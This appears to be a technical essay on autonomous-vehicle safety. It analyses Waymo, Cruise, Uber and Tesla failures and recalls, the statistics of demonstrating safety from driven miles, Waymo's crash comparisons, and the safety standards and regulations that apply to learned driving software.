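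The update may have reduced the weekly rate of incidents even though a majority happened after it, because the later period was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. If all the earlier incidents fell in those weeks and the later ones were spread over the next 35 or so school weeks, a bare majority would be consistent with the weekly rate falling to a quarter of its earlier level. If the later incidents all happened by the end of March, within about 15 school weeks, the rate would have fallen only to about 60 per cent. In either case, the update did not eliminate the problem. NHTSA has yet to establish how many of the later incidents involved the original fault, a remote agent or something else.

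### A crash that may have involved no faulty part

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road from between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Waymo says its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

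NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The difference matters because braking distance depends on the square of speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced the car's squared speed by 253 mph² (289 − 36). Stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only 225 mph², so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached the student. This comparison ignores how a lower speed would have changed the timing, but it suggests that the important decision was how fast to drive past a school at drop-off time, before there was a child to detect. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools, including whether they keep to posted limits.

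### Flooded roads and closed lanes

In the flood case, perception worked but the response was inadequate. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on faster roads, and doesn't explain why the system didn't stop. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is also dangerous. A planner that weighs both risks needs a good estimate of the water's depth, which is hard to get from its surface.

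Waymo's interim remedy used map changes and weather restrictions to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding, but it did not change the decision itself. These measures narrow the operational design domain and work only as well as the forecasts and maps behind them. NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to describe a final remedy.

The freeway work zone incidents involved at least two kinds of failure. Six events occurred in Phoenix before the seven cars drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area in May 2026. Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that on 11 and 19 April its cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them into work zones. That is a perception failure, perhaps combined with missing map information, since the closures had been scheduled.

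Waymo attributed the May events to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the work zone. The repair depends on the cause, because better perception won't help if the software recognised the zone but ranked another danger higher. For example, if a lorry drifts towards the car, the software may score the empty lane behind the cones as the safest place to go.

Waymo's remedy addressed both possible faults. The company improved the recognition of work zones, gave them higher priority than other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also changed its operations to let remote staff help more. Addressing both faults was sensible engineering, but it means that nobody outside the company can tell from the remedy which one was responsible.

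In mid-November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had driven into closed work zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November it filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes and said it was still developing the remedy, so the June update had not been enough.

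### Losing sight of a police officer

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day because its cars failed to stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand at junctions (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall followed a collision. Waymo said the car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The car apparently moved off once it could no longer see the officer who had signalled it to stop.

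In both the Uber and Cruise crashes, the software needed to retain a fact that the sensors were no longer confirming. Uber's software detected a pedestrian and then discarded her past positions. Cruise's software tracked a pedestrian and then lost her when she fell beside the car. If an officer orders a driver to stop and then disappears behind a bus, the driver assumes that the officer is still there and that the order still applies. Programmers can add this kind of memory by hand, as Autoware's did by keeping obstacles on the list for a set time after the obstacles disappeared. Deciding how long each kind of fact should last is harder, because some facts, such as an officer's order to stop, have no fixed duration.

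### Tesla: an inquiry without a visible chain of steps

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, after reports that cars had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes. A human driver must supervise the system, so each violation also means that a driver did not or could not intervene in time.

The reports show what the cars did but not why. Suppose a car stops at a red light and then sets off before it turns green. Someone watching from the pavement could not distinguish between three possible causes. The network may have mistaken another lane's green arrow for its own signal. It may have represented the red light correctly but responded more strongly to the car alongside, because neighbouring cars usually set off together in the training recordings. Or it may have been imitating drivers who jump the lights.

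Some drivers complained that the car's screen showed the wrong colour for the traffic light. This suggests that perception failed, but the planned path may not depend on what the screen shows.

Tesla's engineers could test these explanations by replaying a recording with the light changed or the neighbouring car removed, much as Manalu and colleagues did with other driving models. Outsiders can't run such tests because they don't have the network, the recordings or the exact software version.

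Finding which part failed is harder in an end-to-end design because there may be no separate list of objects or priorities to check. But outsiders can learn little more about a system with distinct parts unless its developer publishes the logs. Because of Waymo's "and/or" wording, the causes of the May work-zone failures are about as unclear to the public as those of Tesla's red-light violations.

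### The cases compared

The table summarises the known or likely failures. It leaves out the Santa Monica crash, for which investigators have not identified a faulty part. A dash means nothing published points to that kind of failure.

| Case | Perception | Rule or priority | Interface | Human | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Unstable labels | No allowance for crossing away from crosswalks | Past positions dropped when the label changed | Operator not watching the road | Delayed braking; factory braking off |
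| Cruise, 2023 | Lost the pedestrian; misread the impact and the lane | – | Earlier track of the pedestrian not used | – | Pulled over and dragged her |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | – | Clearing the way ranked above staying stopped | New predictions triggered an old feature | – | – |
| Waymo, Austin, January 2026 | Unsure about the signals | – | One answer released the car | Agent answered "No" | – |
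| Waymo, flood, 2026 | – | Slowed but did not stop | – | – | – |
| Waymo, Phoenix work zones, 2026 | Missed closure signs | – | – | – | – |
| Waymo, Bay Area work zones, May 2026 | Possible | Possible | – | – | – |
| Waymo, police officer, 2026 | Lost sight of the officer | Possible | Possible | – | – |
| Tesla, red lights | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Driver did not intervene in time | – |

In six of the nine cases, the vehicle had detected the person, bus, officer or water before it did the wrong thing, so better detection alone would probably not have prevented most of these failures. The cases suggest that other parts of the system can fail as well as learned perception.

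The count can't support a stronger conclusion, because these cases are not a representative sample. Some came to light because they were filmed, for example by the cameras that Austin's school buses carry to record passing cars. A car that misjudges a flooded lane or a hand signal without hitting anything may leave no public record. The table also doesn't show how often each kind of failure occurs per mile, or how many crashes the same parts prevented.

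Faults of rule and priority may also be over-represented because they are easier to describe. The sentence "The car put clearing the road ahead of waiting for the bus" fully explains one such fault. When a network misses a closure sign, its developers may never find such an explanation, and the company can report only that the car did not recognise the sign.

A "rule or priority" could be learned as well as hand-written. Uber's crash is the only one for which public documents describe the faulty rules in detail, and that software dates from 2018. Waymo writes that its software "reasoned" that it should drive past a school bus, which could describe explicit logic or the output of a trained planner. If training produced that priority, the school-bus failures are evidence against learning rather than against rules. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank on NHTSA's recall form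 in its 2025 school-bus report and in its flood and work-zone reports of May to July 2026.

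## What evidence is accepted when proof is not available?

Crash investigations show how vehicles fail, but anyone deciding whether to allow them on the road also needs to know how often they fail. Nobody can prove that a whole driving system is safe, so developers and regulators combine crash statistics, tests and engineering arguments.

### The arithmetic of miles without a death

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. If a fleet has done this, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

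(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

For small F, the left side is close to e^(−nF), so nF is about −ln 0.05, or 3. The fleet's death rate is therefore below about 3/n.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far an autonomous fleet would have to drive to show that it is no worse than human drivers, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to almost 580 million.

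Measuring the fatality rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. With x deaths, the relative uncertainty at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.96/√x. An estimate within 20 per cent therefore needs 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human fatality rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before they released their cars.

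Waymo's fleet covered about 51 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would take about 70 weeks to drive 275 million miles, but 43 years to drive 8.8 billion. However, Waymo collects this evidence after release, while carrying passengers.

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so it takes less driving to measure their rate. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, estimated that about a million miles could be enough to show that autonomous vehicles crash no more often than human drivers. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. Crash rates can stand in for death rates only if a crash is about as likely to kill as before, which might not be true if the mix of crashes changes or passengers stop wearing seat belts.

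Testing can reveal a poor system much faster than it can confirm a good one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. Autoware showed 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, so that version can be rejected without millions of miles of testing.

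Engineers can also use simulation to concentrate on rare dangers. Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the car crashes in one of every 1,000 such cut-ins. On the road, that is one crash every 10 million miles. A simulator that produces only these cut-ins would show about one crash per 1,000 runs. Engineers can then multiply that rate by the frequency of cut-ins on the road to estimate crashes per mile, but the estimate omits every danger they didn't simulate.

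### Why past success needs other evidence

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing for software whose failure could kill. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered targets as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340 years with 1,000 computers running continuously.

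Multiplying the failure rates of two independently written programs gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are independent. Testing for that independence to the required precision takes as long as testing the finished system. The same difficulty affects claims that a learned driver and its checker fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a period without failures. Suppose the observer starts with no reason to favour any failure rate and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is

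t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Much stronger confidence requires evidence from before the test, such as proofs, a simple design or experience with similar systems.

This prior evidence affects how much confidence a driving record justifies. Suppose a car's true death rate is either 0.2 or 2 per 100 million miles. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who began 50 per cent confident in the lower rate should be 86 per cent confident, and someone who began at 90 per cent should reach 98 per cent. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher considers Kalra and Paddock's approach unrealistic, having revisited their calculation with colleagues, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. He adds that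 strong claims remain hard to prove.

A software update weakens the evidence from earlier driving because those miles tested a different system. If an engineer changes one isolated rule, analysis may show which behaviour stays the same. Retraining a network can change its response to any input, so there is less reason to rely on the earlier results. A Waymo release that made cars drive past stopped school buses showed that even an explicit interface doesn't solve this completely.

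*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes resetting the mileage count after major software updates. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by software version would leave too few for reliable comparisons, and that studies of features such as automatic braking also pool different versions and even manufacturers. The pooled miles measure how much harm the service has caused so far, but they are weaker evidence about a newly installed version.

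### What Waymo's crash figures show

Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises. Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million driverless miles. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the reduction in serious-injury crashes as 85 per cent. At the human crash rates Waymo now uses, that means about two crashes where twelve would be expected. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 40 to 98 per cent.

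Waymo reports that by June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows crash counts derived from the company's published results. The last column gives a 95 per cent interval calculated from those counts, treating the human crash rate as exact.

| Crash outcome | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction (%) | Interval (%) |
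|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 | 85–99 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 | 77–85 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 | 79–85 |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93 | 84–97 |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96 | 94–98 |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48 | 36–58 |

The intervals account only for chance, and the choice of human baseline could introduce a larger error. Waymo builds its baseline from police records and traffic volumes for passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It assumes that 32 per cent of injuries are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700 and the reduction from 82 to 74 per cent. The reduction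 in airbag crashes is also 82 per cent, with no such correction.

The weighting matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix. If San Francisco's drivers were as safe as those in Phoenix, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would still be 66 per cent lower than theirs.

The serious-injury result is less robust. Waymo counts a crash as causing serious injury only once a police report confirms the severity, and otherwise records the severity as unknown. If three more crashes qualified, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent, which is still large. But three cases are a weak basis for distinguishing between those two figures.

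The raw number of crashes is also misleading. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months. Companies have had to report very minor contacts that human drivers rarely report. In 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes with vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

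### Do independent researchers find the same?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, analysed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Its researchers removed duplicates and events that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Of the 736 remaining crashes, 22 per cent qualified, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

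In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million miles was 68 per cent below the human rate, with an interval of about 59 to 75 per cent that accounts only for chance. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own result. The difference varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The analysis is independent, but the data are not entirely so, because companies file the crash reports and Waymo supplies the mileage. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

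Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower than those of the general driving population, and its injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Compared with human drivers in the latest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. This weakens the objection, which Infobae attributes to critics, that Waymo's results mostly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking over older cars. Unlike the crash counts, liability claims depend partly on fault, so they largely leave out cases in which another driver ran into a Waymo car.

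Several objections concern the kind of driving being compared. Henry Liu, who led the Michigan tests, told Zipper that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. The company's comparison partly addresses this by excluding human driving on freeways, but its results therefore don't support a claim about freeways. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

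Koopman points out that empty cars have nobody inside to injure. If a robotaxi carries one passenger half the time and is otherwise empty, it averages 0.5 people on board. A taxi with a driver that carries a passenger equally often averages 1.5, so he would expect a third as much harm to the robotaxi's occupants. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that almost half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But empty seats can't explain the 93 per cent reduction in pedestrian injury crashes, and Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

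Missy Cummings objects that a crash rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much remote staff help the cars. Waymo replies that an outside auditor approved its remote assistance programme. Counting the cars and the remote staff together makes sense when the question is public safety. But the crash rate is poor evidence for comparing learned and symbolic software, because it doesn't separate the contributions of the networks, the rules, the checker, the sensors and the staff. It also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens to injure nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

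Even if Waymo's baseline were twice the true human injury rate, its cars would still have had 64 per cent fewer injury crashes. The record of over 200 million miles therefore strongly supports the claim that the service has had fewer injury crashes than average human driving on surface streets in the same areas.

Subtracting Waymo's March totals from its June totals gives a check on recent software. It shows about 27 injury crashes in the last 50.7 million miles, where human drivers would have had roughly 160. These figures are approximate because Waymo may revise earlier data. Resetting the count every quarter, as Koopman's proposal might require, would still leave enough evidence to judge injuries, but far too little to judge deaths.

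### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in roughly their first 127 million driverless miles, though the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this was a higher death rate than the average for American drivers, who drive about 80 million miles per death. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would average 1.6 deaths over that distance and have almost an even chance of two or more.

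The comparison also mixes two ways of counting crashes. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has been in one crash in 100 miles. National death rates divide deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, while a count for one company includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars, so comparing the two directly makes the company look worse.

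If there had still been only two fatal crashes by June 2026, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate would have been about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly twice the rate in the Kalra and Paddock calculation. That evidence would be compatible with a fleet either much safer or considerably more dangerous than human drivers.

Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, accepts that too few miles have been driven to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman estimates that clear comparisons will take about 2 billion miles. Over that distance, a fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would have about 11. The upper limit on its estimated rate would then be 0.9 per 100 million miles, just below the human rate of 1.09.

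Waymo offers indirect evidence from simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars avoid some common causes of death, but simulations of past crashes can't be used to find new kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

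### How standards deal with rules and networks

Developers can't wait for billions of miles of driving before each release, so standards specify other evidence. The main standards for road vehicles divide the assurance work by type of hazard and only partly by type of software.

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. They then trace each safety requirement through the design to the code and its tests. For the most critical software, the standard highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a car is programmed to stop for an object that is both on the list of obstacles and close to the car's path, that decision needs three such tests, one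 with both conditions true and two with a different condition false each time.

Code coverage works poorly as evidence for a trained network. The network's program mostly multiplies and adds, so a single image can execute nearly every line, and no line implements a requirement such as detecting a person in a wheelchair. Complete coverage therefore shows almost nothing about which pedestrians the network will miss.

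ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian in low sun even though its hardware and software work as designed. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such errors and sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then try to make the known hazards acceptably safe and find as many unknown ones as they can. The standard covers poor specifications as well as poor perception. Cruise's rule for pulling over after a side impact would be a poor specification, because it did not account for a person trapped under the car. Hand-written rules therefore need this kind of analysis too.

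ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, engineers set safety requirements for the trained part and trace them to data as well as code. For example, if the trained part must detect wheelchair users, the data must include enough images of them in different lighting, with separate images for testing. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

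UL 4600, a US standard whose development Koopman led, requires developers to make a safety case but does not prescribe a design or a number of test miles. Developers must state their claims, support them with evidence, respond to a long list of possible omissions and have someone independent assess the result. They must also choose measurements that would show during operation if a claim is false.

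Standards for industrial robots often keep the learned part out of the safety function altogether. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, includes methods for letting people work near robot arms. One method stops the arm before a person can reach it. A simplified version of the required distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the reaction time, T_s is the stopping time, B is the robot's stopping distance, and C is an allowance for measurement errors and for a person reaching towards the robot. If a person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, the distance is 0.89 metres plus C. A safety-rated laser scanner can enforce this distance whatever movement a vision-language-action model outputs. Engineers can calculate how often such a scanner will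 fail dangerously from the failure rates of its components, but no handbook gives a comparable rate for a neural network failing to detect a person.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, makes a similar distinction. Makers can assess many machines themselves, but an outside body must assess any safety function that uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A robot that uses such a network to detect people would need this assessment, but one that uses a network only to choose its movements and a conventional scanner to protect people could avoid it. The wording leaves unclear whether the requirement covers a network whose weights no longer change after sale.

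Aviation is stricter about software. Under the DO-178C guidance, developers trace every requirement to code and tests, and a supplement lets formal proofs replace some tests. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed a parallel process for trained networks, which it calls learning assurance. It covers the choice of data, the training and how well the network performs on new inputs. EASA's 2024 guidance is limited to systems that assist people or work with them, so it doesn't cover an aircraft that flies itself without supervision.

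### A small safety case: stopping for pedestrians

Suppose a developer claims that a car stops for pedestrians in its path on dry, level streets at speeds up to 12 m/s (43 km/h). The argument for this claim has one branch for the braking rule and another for the trained detector.

The car takes up to 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more. From 12 m/s it needs

12 × 0.5 + 12² / (2 × 5) = 20.4 metres

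The rule is to brake fully whenever the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path at 24 metres or less. It assumes that the detector first reports every such pedestrian at 25 metres or more, updates ten times a second and is accurate to within a metre.

While the reported distance is more than 24 metres, the true distance is more than 23. By the next report the car has moved at most 1.2 metres, so the pedestrian is more than 21.8 metres away when the rule starts the braking. This proves that the car stops at least 1.4 metres short of the pedestrian.

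The developer can't prove the assumption about the detector, so it sets a target of at most one miss in 10,000 encounters. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 independent encounters without a miss would support that target at 95 per cent confidence. Two misses would raise the number of encounters needed to about 63,000. Thirty images of the same pedestrian count as one encounter, because errors in successive images are rarely independent.

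The table shows how the parts fit together and what would defeat them.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule stops the car in time | Proof from the stated assumptions | Weaker brakes, a longer delay, a pedestrian walking towards the car |
| The car's code follows the rule | Code proof or traced tests | Code that differs from the proved model |
| The detector reports pedestrians in time | 30,000 encounters without a miss | Unrepresentative tests, missed labels, retraining |
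| The assumptions hold on the road | Brake tests, weather limits, monitoring | Rain, worn tyres, a new city |

On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the car needs 30 metres to stop and could hit the pedestrian at about 7 m/s. On a dry road, a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.4 m/s covers about 4 metres before the car stops, which is more than the 1.4-metre margin. The proof doesn't apply in either case, or when someone steps from behind a van 10 metres ahead. The developer needs a separate claim for that last case, about driving slowly near places where people may be hidden.

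The detector's results can be misleading in other ways. If only 300 of the 30,000 encounters involve wheelchair users and the detector misses none of them, this shows only that its miss rate for that group is below about 1 per cent. If people use the car's own lidar to label the test images, a pedestrian invisible to the lidar may be missing from both the detector's output and the list of correct answers. If engineers keep adjusting the network until it passes the same test, the score no longer shows how the network handles new pedestrians.

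Suppose the braking assumptions fail in one encounter in 1,000, for example because the road is wetter than the car's software estimates. The probability that at least one branch fails is then at most

0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011

Most of this risk comes from the branch covered by the proof. A better estimate of the road's grip would reduce it, but testing the detector on another million pedestrians would hardly help.

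Even the detector's target of one miss in 10,000 may be too weak. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 miles, that target allows one miss every million miles. In Waymo's cities, human drivers injure pedestrians in about 0.34 crashes per million miles. If every miss caused an injury, the detector could miss at most about one pedestrian in 29,000 to match them. The developer could test for that lower miss rate or add a checker with its own sensors, but the checker would require evidence about how often both systems miss the same person.

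Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such assumptions into the interface between the network and the rest of the system. The detector should report its uncertainty and the conditions in which its output is valid, and should return "unknown" when those conditions fail. They also recommend updating this interface description with each new version of the model and its training data. In the example, the developer could log every pedestrian who was already visible in the car's path but whom the detector first reported at less than 25 metres. Each such late detection contradicts the safety case, even if the car stops in time.

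### What regulators ask for

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces new vehicles. They cover whether the system meets its requirements, how it performs, whether known risks are under control and whether monitoring can find new ones. Waymo then checks its predictions against crash data. Its own committees make the decisions, so outsiders still need a way to test their judgement.

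US federal law doesn't require approval of driving software before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA collects crash reports and can act on defects afterwards. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their mileage, which is needed to calculate crash rates.

California requires permits for autonomous vehicles. Its 2026 rules call for a safety case, set minimum test distances and require reports on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. A light vehicle must cover at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage. Driving that distance without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below 60 per million miles, a limit far above the 1.9 reported crashes per million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers. The test can screen out a system as weak as the Autoware version tested in Michigan, but most of the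 evidence for safety has to come from elsewhere. The state can also restrict a permit after deployment, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving.

The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers must analyse hazards, show how they manage safety, test the vehicle in a range of scenarios and report on its performance in use. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the 3/n rule, showing that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. Authorities approving a new vehicle must therefore rely mainly on audits, simulation and scenario tests.

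The United Nations already has a regulation for automated lane keeping. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to the UN's vehicle regulation forum for a vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and a safety case, which authorities check with track and road tests. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems. The draft doesn't require a particular kind of software, so a developer could use an end-to-end network if it can produce this evidence.
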